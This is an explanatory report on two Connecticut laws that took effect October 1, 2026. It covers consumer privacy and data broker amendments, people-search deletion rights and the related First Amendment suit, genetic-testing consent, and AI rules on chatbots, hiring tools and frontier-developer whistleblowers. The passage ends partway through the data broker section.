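# Connecticut's technology laws of October 1, 2026: privacy, facial recognition, minors' social media and AI workforce rules beside the AI act

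## The two acts and what began on October 1, 2026

Connecticut enacted two technology laws in May 2026, and large parts of both took effect on October 1. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), also called SB 4 or Public Act 26-64, limits what businesses may do with people's personal data. It applies to companies that trade in such data, shops that scan faces, retailers that set a different price for each shopper, and firms that sell genetic tests directly to the public. The General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also called SB 5 or Public Act 26-15, mostly concerns artificial intelligence, from companion chatbots to hiring software. It also restricts what social media companies may show to minors and sets up many programs on AI skills and jobs.

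The minors' social media rules are section 39 of SB 5, the AI workforce measures are mostly in sections 17 to 31 of the same act, and the facial recognition rule is section 16 of SB 4. Press reports made the two acts look like more than two laws. *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026) described "a slew of new laws" on AI workforce development, minors' social media, facial recognition and more, and *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month* (Roman, 2026) also referred to several. Nearly 100 Connecticut laws took full or partial effect on the same day (Sharp, 2026, *CT laws effective Oct. 1*), which probably added to the confusion.

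SB 5 is officially titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety", but it is also known as the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act. Supporters gave it that name, which does not appear in its text, on May 1, the day of the final vote. The legislature's AI Caucus used the name that day in Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026).

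### How the bills passed

The joint General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, formally introduced both bills. Its Senate co-chair, James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, was their lead author. Twenty-three of the 36 senators co-sponsored both.

Maroney's earlier AI bill, from 2025, was Senate Bill 2, according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026). It passed the Senate after a last-minute deal, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto because he feared that heavy regulation would hurt businesses, and the House declined to vote on it. Other AI proposals had failed in earlier years because the governor, the Senate and the House each wanted something different.

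The change in 2026 was a bargain between Maroney and Lamont. As CT Mirror (2026) reported, legislators amended SB 5 to include parts of two bills that the governor had requested, Senate Bill 86 and House Bill 5037. These parts added the rules on minors' social media and chatbots, as well as the idea of a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which companies test new products under relaxed rules. The bargain largely explains why the act opens with AI subscriptions and ends with social media feeds. The enacted text scaled back the sandbox, only ordering a state commissioner to draw up a plan and send recommendations to the governor and legislature by January 1, 2028.

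Both bills passed by wide margins. The Senate passed SB 5 by 32 to 4 on April 21, after adopting an amendment that replaced the whole text, and the House followed by 131 to 17 on May 1. LegiScan's *CT SB00004* (2026) lists the votes on SB 4 as 31 to 4 in the Senate on April 23 and 141 to 6 in the House on May 4.

Despite those margins, the bills met strong objections, mostly in the Senate and mostly about their effect on business. CT Mirror (2026), covering the Senate debate on SB 4, quoted Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican from Fairfield, calling the two bills "a double whammy on Connecticut businesses". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that SB 4 would put local companies at a disadvantage without doing much for privacy. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association thought the definition of "data broker" was so broad that it could cover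 firms that didn't know they were brokers. Maroney answered that the bill had already been revised several times to address such concerns. He also pointed to the 2025 killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, whose home address the alleged shooter found through information that data brokers had compiled.

In the House, several Republicans backed SB 5 and said that changes to the bill had addressed many of their concerns about small firms. The sharpest doubt came from Representative Bill Buckbee, a Republican from New Milford, who said the rules for minors felt "more like theater" because a state can do little to regulate the internet.

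Maroney and the Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, first planned to ban facial recognition software in the state, after reports that grocery stores were using it to track shoppers, but they settled for regulating it. Other provisions were also dropped but remain in the official record, which can mislead readers. The Connecticut General Assembly's history of SB 4 still opens with a statement of purpose from the drafting stage, and LegiScan repeats it as the bill's summary. That statement lists tariff cost estimates on new cars, limits on license plate reader data in government contracts, and a narrower exemption from privacy law for some employment decisions, none of which are in the enacted SB 4. The statement attached to SB 5 likewise describes an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office that the final act does not create.

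Lamont signed both bills on Wednesday, May 27, 2026. Nobody disputes the date for SB 5, because the act's last page records it, but sources disagree about SB 4. Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules* dates the signing to a Friday, some time after SB 5. However, the copy of SB 4 that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) published after the signing ends with "Approved May 27, 2026", and the bill history and LegiScan give the same date, which should settle the date.

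### The privacy law that SB 4 amends

Much of SB 4 amends an older statute, the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA). The legislature passed the CTDPA in 2022 and it took effect in July 2023, which is presumably why CT Mirror (2026) gave both years for it when reporting on the House vote on SB 4. Connecticut was the fifth state with a general consumer privacy law.

The CTDPA places most of its duties on a *controller*, a person or company that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A supermarket that runs a loyalty program is a controller, and the cloud company that stores the program's records on the supermarket's instructions is a *processor*, which has lighter duties.

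*Personal data* means any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. It excludes de-identified data, which nobody can reasonably trace to an individual, and publicly available information, such as government records and widely distributed media. SB 4 narrowed what counts as publicly available, a change aimed at people-search websites.

The law protects *consumers*, meaning Connecticut residents who are not acting in a commercial or employment context. A nurse in Hartford is a consumer when she orders shoes online, but not when she writes to her hospital's payroll office about her wages.

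*Sensitive data* is a category of personal data that covers racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health conditions and treatment, sexual orientation, transgender or nonbinary status, immigration status, status as a crime victim, genetic and biometric data, neural data (measurements of the central nervous system), bank login details, government identification numbers, data that a controller knows come from a child, and precise location (accurate to within 1,750 feet). A controller may process sensitive data only if the processing is reasonably necessary for its purpose and the consumer consents. Consent requires a clear affirmative act. Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up or agreeing through a deceptive design does not count. For a young child's data, the controller must follow the federal children's privacy law instead.

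Consumers may also ask to see their data, correct it, delete it or take a copy elsewhere. They may request a list of the third parties to which a controller has sold personal data. They may opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used in an automated decision about something important, such as a loan, a home, a job or health care. *Profiling* here means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person. Someone who has been subject to such a decision may, where feasible, question the result and learn the reason for it.

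Only businesses covered by the CTDPA have to honor these rights. Under the 2022 law, a business was covered if in the previous year it handled the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, not counting data used only to complete a payment. The threshold was 25,000 for businesses that earned more than a quarter of their gross revenue from selling personal data. Public Act 25-113, passed in 2025 and effective July 1, 2026, cut the main threshold to 35,000 and dropped the revenue test. It also extended the CTDPA to businesses of any size that process any sensitive data beyond what a payment requires or that offer personal data for sale.

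The new thresholds matter a good deal for SB 4. A corner store that matches shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves is processing biometric data, so the CTDPA applies to it no matter how few customers it has. Under the old thresholds, the CTDPA would almost certainly not have covered the store.

The CTDPA still largely exempts state and local agencies, nonprofits, colleges and health care organizations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, as well as many banks and insurers. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), a press release of September 16, warns consumers that the law does not reach every business, partly because of "specific revenue thresholds". That phrase fits the 2022 test better than the tests in Public Act 25-113.

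EPIC's *Connecticut Enacts Third Update to CT Data Privacy Act* (2026) counts SB 4 and another 2026 bill, House Bill 5563, as the third round of amendments to the CTDPA, after those of 2023 and 2025. The 2023 changes dealt mainly with health data and minors' use of online services. The 2025 changes widened the act's coverage, added neural data, bank credentials and identification numbers to the list of sensitive data, and created the right to question a profiling decision. They also barred controllers from selling the data of consumers they know to be between 13 and 17 or using those data for targeted advertising. The 2025 changes took effect in July 2026 and SB 4 in October, so businesses had to adjust to two new versions of the CTDPA within three months.

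Only sections 12 to 16 of SB 4 amend the CTDPA. They contain the narrower definition of publicly available information, a wider right to deletion, the ban on selling precise location data and the facial recognition rule, all of which are subject to the CTDPA's thresholds and exemptions. The rest of SB 4 has its own coverage rules. A retailer too small for the CTDPA may still have to tell shoppers online that software used their personal data to raise a price, because that rule applies to anyone doing business in the state except certain insurers, banks and other financial firms. The definition of "consumer" also changes in the sections on genetic tests and streaming advertisements, where it covers people physically present in Connecticut, whether or not they live there.

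Connecticut enforces most of the new consumer rules through another older statute, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in trade or commerce. Violating one of these rules is an unfair or deceptive practice under CUTPA, and usually only the Attorney General can pursue it.

### SB 5's rules on AI

Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose in writing any usage limits and any discretion to reduce the service, and must get the customer's written acceptance before charging. Operators of AI companions, chatbots that respond in humanlike ways and can sustain a relationship across conversations, must detect signs of suicide risk and stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. For minors, they must also block romantic and manipulative exchanges. Employers must give written notice before software plays a substantial part in a decision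 to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone. Makers of public image, audio or video generators with more than a million monthly users must, where reasonable, attach provenance data, which record where a file came from. Frontier developers, who train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, may not punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks.

### Which duties began, and which come later

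Most of SB 5's AI rules and every section of SB 4 took effect on October 1, 2026. The effective date is when a section becomes law. Several sections also have a compliance date, which is when people must start obeying them and can be much later. The employment notice rule, for example, became law on October 1, 2026 but applies only to employers who deploy a tool on or after October 1, 2027. The table gives both dates for the main provisions.

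| Provision | Act and section | Effective date | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Binding on October 1, 2026* | | | |
| Written notices for AI subscriptions | SB 5, sec. 1 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers at frontier developers | SB 5, sec. 2 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Use of a hiring tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint | SB 5, secs. 13–14 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
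| Provenance data in generated images, audio and video | SB 5, sec. 15 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Employers disclose whether mass layoffs relate to AI | SB 5, sec. 26 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| State agencies follow state policies when using or buying AI | SB 5, sec. 38 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Limits on pricing with personal data | SB 4, sec. 11 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
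| Wider right to delete online profiles | SB 4, secs. 12–13 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Ban on selling precise location data | SB 4, secs. 14–15 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Facial recognition signs and database limit | SB 4, sec. 16 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| Consent and control rules for genetic tests | SB 4, secs. 17–19 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
| *Binding later* | | | |
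| Data brokers register with the state | SB 4, sec. 2 | October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Anonymous reporting channel at large frontier developers | SB 5, sec. 2 | October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Companion chatbot rules | SB 5, secs. 4–6 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Limit on the volume of streaming advertisements | SB 4, sec. 20 | October 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 |
| Notices about automated employment decisions | SB 5, secs. 8–10 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2027 |
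| Social media rules for minors | SB 5, sec. 39 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 |
| Data brokers act on centralized deletion requests | SB 4, sec. 5 | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2028 |

Section 2 of SB 5 appears twice because its duties start at different times. From October 1, 2026, the ban on retaliation applied to every frontier developer doing business in the state. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027.

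SB 5 does not spell out how the employment date applies to tools already in use. It defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer that began using its screening software in September 2027 might claim that it deployed nothing after the cutoff and need not give notice. The better reading is probably that each use of the software to help make a decision counts as deployment, since section 10 refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for that purpose.

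A few parts of SB 5 started before October. The section creating the Connecticut AI Academy, a state program of online courses, took effect on July 1, 2026, and requires the academy to be established by December 31, 2026. A university study of AI's effect on jobs began as soon as the act became law.

The Attorney General's September release is a poor guide to these dates. It opens with new consumer rights "beginning October 1, 2026", then lists the chatbot rules and the employment notices without a later date for either, although it gives January 1, 2027 for data broker registration. Operators do not have to provide parental controls on companion chatbots until January 1, 2027, though a parent reading the release could fairly have expected them by October. Job applicants must wait until October 1, 2027 for their notices. The release also presents the self-harm protocol as a duty of companies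 that offer chatbots to children, but SB 5 requires it for users of any age.

One employment rule on the list did take effect on October 1, 2026. An employer facing a discrimination complaint can no longer defend itself by pointing to the software it used, though the state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested the software for bias and what it did about the results.

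## New control over online profiles and genetic test results

Until October 1, 2026, a Connecticut resident who found her home address and her relatives' names on a people-search website usually could not use the CTDPA to make the company delete them. The right to delete did not cover publicly available information, and the company could say that everything on the page came from public records. Section 12 of SB 4 narrows the category of publicly available information, and section 13 lets people delete some information that still falls within it.

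People-search companies collect scattered records about a person, put them on one page and sell access to it. Bloomberg Law's *Spokeo Faces New Privacy, IP Suit Over Personal Data Sales* (2023) covered a complaint by Alabama residents against Spokeo, one of the better-known sites. According to the complaint, Spokeo's profiles include a person's relatives, home address and phone number.

Connecticut residents have also complained about people-search sites. *Connecticut's Privacy Report Highlights Rising Expectations for Businesses* (Singer, Hutnik and deLorimier, 2026) summarizes the Attorney General's latest enforcement report on the CTDPA. Nearly a third of the complaints in that report involved companies or data that the CTDPA might exempt. These included people-search sites and data brokers that relied on the broad definition of publicly available information. People-search sites alone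 must account for a smaller share, but the Attorney General again asked the legislature to narrow the definition.

The legislature did so in SB 4. Soon afterwards it used House Bill 5222, a consumer protection bill, to replace several other parts of the act, including those on data brokers and facial recognition. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, lists no changes to the sections on public information, new purposes or genetic tests.

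### What still counts as public

Information is publicly available if it comes from government records or widely distributed media, or if a business has good reason to believe that the person lawfully made it public. A deed in a town's land records qualifies. SB 4 keeps this core and adds six exclusions:

- information that a person puts on a public website but reasonably expects to stay private, for instance because she limited the post to certain people
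- personal data that someone creates by combining public information with other personal data
- genetic data, unless the person made them public
- obscene images, as federal law uses the term
- intimate images known to be nonconsensual
- computer-generated intimate images known to be nonconsensual

The main effect of the exclusion for restricted posts is to stop companies from arguing that those posts are public. A photograph shared with 80 friends was arguably never available to the general public, but a company that obtained it could have claimed otherwise. SB 4 gives audience restrictions as one example of a reasonable expectation of privacy and leaves courts to decide what else qualifies. They may also have to decide whether someone with thousands of approved followers still has that expectation.

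The exclusion for combined data probably matters most to business. The law firm Proskauer (2026) advises companies to stop assuming that information is exempt just because it came from a public website or record, and to trace where each piece of a profile came from. A company that mixes its sources and cannot separate them will find it hard to show which parts still count as public.

SB 4 loosened the seventh exclusion, which covers biometric data. The version of the act published by the Connecticut General Assembly shows the deleted wording in brackets. Under the old wording, biometric data about a specific consumer were not public if a business collected them without the person's *consent*. Now the exclusion applies only if a business collected them without the person's *knowledge*. A shop that puts up a sign about its face scanners but never asks permission could say that its customers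 knew. The practical effect is likely to be small, because to count as public, the scans would also have to appear in government records or the media, or the customers would have to publish them.

SB 4 also dropped the word "lawfully" from the part of the definition covering government records and the media. Illegally leaked information might therefore count as public once newspapers print it. The new definition is narrower overall, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) and EPIC both say, but these two changes broaden it.

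### The right to delete a public profile

Section 13 extends the CTDPA's right of deletion to public information that a company either offers for sale or has collated and combined into a profile of the consumer that it shows to users of a public website. A consumer may also delete any inference that the company drew from such information.

Under SB 4, a Connecticut resident can have a profile deleted whether or not the website charges for it. This includes the free previews that people-search sites often show to persuade visitors to subscribe. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reported a preliminary deal over such previews between Spokeo and plaintiffs from nine states, who alleged that the company had used their private information in "teaser profiles" to sell subscriptions.

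If a company offers information for sale, the deletion right applies even without a profile or website. A firm that sells roofing companies a spreadsheet of recent home buyers must remove a buyer who asks, even if every line comes from the land records. In the September release, the Connecticut Attorney General mentioned only deletion rights "related to consumer profiles", so readers could easily miss this rule.

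A request under section 13 goes to one company at a time. From October 2028, a central state system will pass requests to all registered data brokers at once. A company that receives a section 13 request may take reasonable steps to check that it comes from the person concerned. The company may also keep what it needs to obey other laws, defend itself in court or prevent fraud, because the CTDPA's general exceptions apply.

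A drafting problem could let a few companies avoid the new deletion right. The CTDPA's duties apply to controllers, who by definition handle personal data, and public information is still not personal data, even where section 13 lets people delete it. A company that handled only public records could therefore argue that it is not a controller and need not answer any requests. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of the new right. Few people-search sites could honestly make it, because they hold their subscribers' account details and often add information from commercial sources.

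### One profile before and after October 1

Imagine a people-search site has a page about Ellen Novak, a retired teacher in Norwich. The site took her address and the price of her house from the town's land records, and her party registration from the voter list. It bought her mobile number from a marketing firm. Its software estimated her income from the price of the house.

| Item on the page | Before October 1, 2026 | Since October 1, 2026 |
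|---|---|---|
| Address and house price, from land records | Public information, with no right to delete | Novak can have it deleted |
| Party registration, from the voter list | Public information, with no right to delete | Novak can have it deleted |
| Mobile number, from a marketing firm | Personal data, which Novak could have deleted | No change |
| Estimated income, from the house price | Unclear, since the estimate was not itself public | Novak can have it deleted |

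Before October 1, Novak could have forced the site to remove her phone number, but a stranger could still have used the page to find her house. Now she can have the whole profile deleted.

By combining the phone number with public records, the site has probably created personal data, so the CTDPA's other rights should cover the combined profile too. Novak can have the page corrected if it lists the wrong party, and she can opt out of the sale of the profile. If the site had used only land and voter records, she could still have had the profile deleted, but she would have had no clear right to correct it. That is an odd result for someone who only wants the listing to be accurate.

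The town clerk and the registrar of voters keep their original records either way. Someone determined to find Novak can still search them, but that takes more effort and requires knowing which town to try.

### The lawsuit by Spokeo and other people-search companies

By mid-September 2026, before the new deletion right took effect, Spokeo and several other people-search companies had sued the Attorney General in federal court. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, they call the right "first-of-its-kind" and say it singles out companies that publish publicly available material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a law, so the companies have to honor deletion requests unless a judge orders otherwise.

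Their case rests on the First Amendment, which protects the publication of facts as well as opinions. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*, a test that few laws pass. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

People-search companies have made similar arguments before. Law Commentary's *Class Action Suit Filed Against Websites for Using Names and Identities* described a different case, in which people sued such sites for using their names without permission. The companies replied that they were only republishing public records and that any content-based restriction on doing so must face strict scrutiny. They claimed similar protection for their subscription ads.

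The people-search companies also have a useful precedent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech and objected that it burdened drug marketers while leaving others free to use the same records. The companies similarly complain that Connecticut singles them out.

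The breadth of section 13 may help them too. It covers public information that anyone subject to the CTDPA "made available for sale", which, read literally, could include an article in a newspaper's paid archive. The legislature addressed this danger in the data broker part of SB 4 by exempting the sale of digital access to newspapers, books and journals, but section 13 has no such exemption. The original 2022 act bars reading the CTDPA in a way that would harm freedom of speech or of the press. That clause should protect newspapers, but Spokeo could argue that it protects its own pages as well.

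Connecticut has reasonable counterarguments. Section 13 doesn't stop anyone from reading a deed or reporting what it contains. A company has to delete a profile only when the person in it asks, and the official record remains in place. The state can also argue that compiling records causes harm that the separate records don't. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists even though parts of it were public. However, that case concerned a freedom of information statute, not a limit on what private companies may publish.

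Safety is another aim of the bill. During the debate, Maroney pointed to the killing of Melissa Hortman. Mitchell quoted Schwartz, a supporter whose organization helped build California's data broker law, as saying that SB 4 would make it harder to stalk people, steal their identities or target them with scams. A court would probably accept these as important aims, but whether section 13 goes further than they require is a harder question. The section lets anyone delete any part of a profile, including facts of little use to a stalker, such as the year someone bought a boat.

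The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, is already reviewing whether a narrower law is constitutional. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses. Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight* reports that a federal judge refused to pause dozens of lawsuits under the law during that review. Connecticut is in a different circuit, so the Third Circuit's decision would not bind its courts. But if even a law about the home addresses of people at special risk proved unconstitutional, Connecticut's broader right would look very hard to defend.

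The state will probably lose if the court treats a people-search profile like a newspaper article, but it has a fair chance if the court sees the profile as a commercial product, more like a credit report. Even a ruling against section 13 might not restore the old position, because the narrower definition in section 12 could survive. A page like Novak's, which mixes public records with a purchased phone number, would then probably still be personal data, and she could have it deleted on that ground.

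### Using old data for a new purpose

Section 14 deals with companies that collect personal data for one reason and later want to use it for another. Under the earlier wording of the CTDPA, a controller needed consent for any "material new purpose" that was neither reasonably necessary to the purposes it had disclosed nor compatible with them. SB 4 deletes the word "material".

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must now decide whether that use is reasonably necessary to the original purpose or compatible with it. It must consider what the consumer reasonably expected when handing over the data, how closely the two purposes are related, and how the new use might affect the consumer. It must also consider its relationship with the consumer and any added safeguards, such as encryption. If the new use is neither necessary nor compatible, the controller needs the consumer's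 consent.

If a grocery delivery company collects customers' addresses and orders to deliver their food, using those records to plan faster routes is plainly compatible with that purpose. Using them to guess which customers have diabetes and advertise medicine to those customers is almost certainly not, and would also fall under the CTDPA's separate rules on health data.

Deleting the word "material" changes nothing in cases like these, but it matters in borderline ones. Suppose the company wants to use order histories to test new accounting software. Before October 1 it could have said that this purpose was too minor to be "material" and offered no further defense. Now it has to defend the use as compatible, which it can probably do if it removes customers' names first. Most companies that already took the test seriously will notice little difference.

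### Genetic tests and the 23andMe bankruptcy

A new use or a new owner can matter a great deal for genetic data. In March 2025 the DNA testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, which put the genetic data of about 15 million customers up for sale. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company could not hand over the data without each customer's consent. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, outbid the drug company Regeneron and bought the business for $305 million.

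Connecticut had no separate law for such companies. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Attorney General's latest enforcement report urged the legislature to pass one. The office then proposed its own bill and announced testimony supporting it on February 18 (Connecticut Attorney General, 2026). This effort led to Sections 17 to 19 of SB 4.

The genetic data rules apply to anyone doing business in Connecticut who offers genetic tests directly to consumers, or who regularly collects, uses or analyzes genetic data that consumers provide. This covers a website where people upload the file from an earlier DNA test to look for relatives, even though it doesn't collect saliva samples. Doctors and other licensed professionals are exempt when they order a test for a medical purpose. There is no minimum size, and the CTDPA's exemption for nonprofits doesn't apply, which matters because a nonprofit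 bought 23andMe.

#### A property right in samples and results

Section 18 gives consumers a property right in their biological samples and test results, and exclusive control over how a company collects, uses, keeps, discloses or destroys them. Proskauer considers this notable because most state privacy laws give people control over information without calling it property. The Future of Privacy Forum calls it "slightly unusual" and compares it to a Texas law.

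The legal effect of the word "property" is uncertain. A car's owner can sue someone who takes it, whether or not the Attorney General acts. A consumer might argue that she can likewise sue a testing company that sold her results, because it took her property. Section 19 makes violations of the detailed rules an unfair trade practice, lets only the Attorney General enforce them, and provides that "this section" creates no right to sue. But the property right is in section 18, which has no such provision. The company would answer that section 19 also requires it to respect the rights in section 18, so the legislature must have meant the Attorney General to enforce both. The company's reading seems more likely, but the wording does not clearly rule out a consumer lawsuit.

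#### When a company must ask

When someone in Connecticut orders an ancestry test, the company must explain its policies on genetic data before taking payment or a saliva sample. It then needs the customer's *express consent*, which means a clear yes to a prominent notice about a specific purpose. Before the customer agrees, the company must explain how it may disclose the data and identify everyone who may see the results, including outside vendors.

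This first consent covers the test itself. The company has to ask him separately before it:

- gives his genetic data to anyone other than its own vendors and service providers
- uses the data for something other than the main purpose of the test, such as developing a drug
- keeps his saliva after the test is finished

The company also needs informed consent if it wants to share the customer's data with outside researchers, or do its own research for publication or general knowledge. This consent must meet the federal rules that protect human subjects, which require more than a checked box.

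Even if he agrees, the company may not give his genetic data to his employer or to anyone that it knows, or should know, will use the data for marketing.

The ban also prohibits a testing company from giving genetic data, for any purpose, to companies that sell health, life or long-term care insurance. Proskauer describes this part as a ban on disclosure to certain insurers "for underwriting purposes", meaning to decide whom to cover and at what price, but the enacted text applies that condition only to other businesses that supply information to insurers. The list omits disability insurers, so a testing company could apparently send them a customer's data with consent.

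The ban on disclosure to life and long-term care insurers probably matters most. Since 2008, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act has kept health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. SB 4 only partly fills this gap, because it stops the testing company from passing on the data but nothing in these sections stops a life insurer from asking an applicant for the results.

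#### Deletion and destruction

A customer can require the company to delete his genetic data, destroy his sample and confirm that it has done so. He can also withdraw his consent to research by the company and by anyone who received the data from it. The CTDPA already gave consumers a right to delete genetic data held by companies it covers. The right to have the sample destroyed is new, and it matters because a laboratory could test stored saliva again.

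Section 19 sets no deadline for any of this, whereas the CTDPA gives a controller at most 15 days to stop processing data after a consumer withdraws consent. The genetic rules don't apply to de-identified data. A company can share genetic data without the person's consent if it removes everything that could reasonably link the data to that person, publicly promises to keep the data de-identified and binds recipients by contract to do the same. How well this protects people is debatable, since a long stretch of DNA is itself close to unique.

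#### What the law would have changed

These rules would have given Connecticut customers a stronger position than the CTDPA did when 23andMe was sold in 2025. The CTDPA's definition of "sale" excludes transfers of a company's assets in a merger or bankruptcy, so its limits on selling data did not apply to a buyer taking over the business.

Section 19 of SB 4 has no exception for bankruptcy. It requires separate consent before a company transfers genetic data to anyone except a vendor or service provider, and a buyer is neither. Under this rule, 23andMe would have had to ask each Connecticut customer and could not have treated silence as consent. Its privacy statement had told customers that it might transfer their data in a bankruptcy, but that would not have met the consent requirement.

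The property right might also have helped. A bankrupt company can generally sell only what it owns, and customers could have argued that their samples and results never belonged to 23andMe. That argument would not have covered the answers many customers gave to questions about their health, because section 18 does not mention them. The consent rules do cover those answers where the company analyzed them alongside a customer's DNA for research or product development.

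Still, a seller would have had several ways around the law. A buyer could acquire the company's shares instead of its assets, so the data would stay with the same company under a new owner, and the company could say it had transferred nothing. The company could also ask every new customer, on a separate screen, to agree to any future sale of the business, although a court might find this too vague to count as consent for a specific purpose. Federal bankruptcy law can also override state law where the two conflict, so a bankruptcy judge might approve a sale that section 19 seems to forbid.

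SB 4 would not have made 23andMe solvent or ensured that the buyer was trustworthy. It also would have done little for customers in other states, since it protects only people who are physically present in Connecticut. A company in financial trouble may not know which of its old customers are in the state.

The consent rule is also limited to genetic data. In late 2026 Attorney General William Tong challenged a plan to auction the private conversations of 21 million users of Character.AI, a chatbot service. According to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private*, the buyer would have had no obligation to protect them. The conversations may contain information as personal as DNA test results, but Character.AI's users cannot rely on section 19, and the CTDPA's exception for transfers of a company's assets could well apply to the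 auction.

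## Data brokers: registration, deletion requests and the ban on selling precise location

Ellen Novak could ask the people-search site to delete her page because she knew the site existed. Most companies that trade in personal data never deal with the people whose details they sell, and few residents could name one. Sections 1 to 10 of SB 4 require these companies to register with the state, which will publish their names. From October 2028, they must also act on requests sent through the central deletion system.

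House Bill 5222, now the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), changed how people verify their requests, added exemptions and raised the maximum fine, so the text of SB 4 is out of date on all three points.

### Who is a data broker

Under SB 4, a *data broker* is any business, or part of a business, that sells or licenses brokered personal data to someone else. *Brokered personal data* means identifying details about a consumer that the business has categorized or organized for sale, such as a name, address, date of birth, mother's maiden name, fingerprint or Social Security number. It also includes relatives' names and addresses, and anything else that would let a reasonable person identify the consumer. Licensing includes charging for access, so a company that sells log-ins to a searchable database is a broker even if it never transfers a file.

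Connecticut's definition of a data broker has no minimum size, and a list of names is enough to meet it. *DROP for data brokers*, a guide from the California Privacy Protection Agency, limits the term to businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no "direct relationship". Connecticut's definition has no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, and the law instead relies on a loosely worded exemption for existing customers. A bicycle shop that sells its mailing list therefore meets the definition and needs the exemption. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association had some reason to worry about firms that didn't know they were brokers.

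### Registration from January 1, 2027

From January 1, 2027, a broker may not sell or license brokered personal data in Connecticut unless it has an active registration with the Department of Consumer Protection. Registration costs $2,500 a year and always expires on December 31.

A registration issued in December 2026 would expire the day before the ban on unregistered sales begins, and the broker would owe another $2,500 to renew it. The department could avoid this by dating the first registrations January 1.

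In its application, a broker must provide its contact details, its website and a page explaining how consumers can use their CTDPA rights. It must state whether it collects data about minors, precise location, or reproductive or sexual health. It must also describe how it will prevent unlawful sales and how far federal credit, financial and health privacy laws regulate it. The department will publish the answers on its own website.

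Unlike Connecticut, California asks data brokers who buys their data. According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers in California must disclose whether in the past year they shared or sold data to the federal government, a state government, law enforcement, developers of generative AI, or a "foreign actor", which means China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. They must also say whether they collect data on immigration status, union membership or sexual orientation. Connecticut's commissioner of consumer protection may require "any other information" for registration, and so could probably add these questions without a new law.

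### One request to every broker

The commissioner must set up the deletion system by July 1, 2028. StateScoop's *Connecticut enacts data privacy updates, new law inspired by California's 'Delete Act'* (2026) described the system and gave October 1 as the date the law takes effect, which could have led readers to expect the system almost two years too early.

The system will be free and available in English, Spanish and any other language that at least 1 percent of the state's population speaks at home. Residents may send a request to every registered broker or exclude some, and they may change their choices once every 45 days. Requests are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

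#### How the state checks a request

SB 4 originally made people verify their deletion requests with a driver's license number, which would have excluded residents who don't drive. Public Act 26-100 lets them submit any information that shows they live in Connecticut. A license number is now optional, and the commissioner may use it only to verify the request. However, the legislature also deleted a sentence barring the commissioner from storing or sharing the number.

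Verification starts on August 15, 2028, but proof that a person lives in Connecticut doesn't prove that the same person sent the request. The commissioner will probably need a further check, such as a code sent to the person's phone.

If the department can't verify a deletion request, brokers may keep the person's data but must treat the request as an opt-out. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research described this as opting out of uses "such as targeted advertisement", but the enacted text refers only to the right to opt out of sales. Because brokers are in the business of selling data, this still gives the person most of what they wanted. The compromise is sensible, since an impostor could stop a broker from selling someone's data but could not have it erased.

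#### When brokers must act

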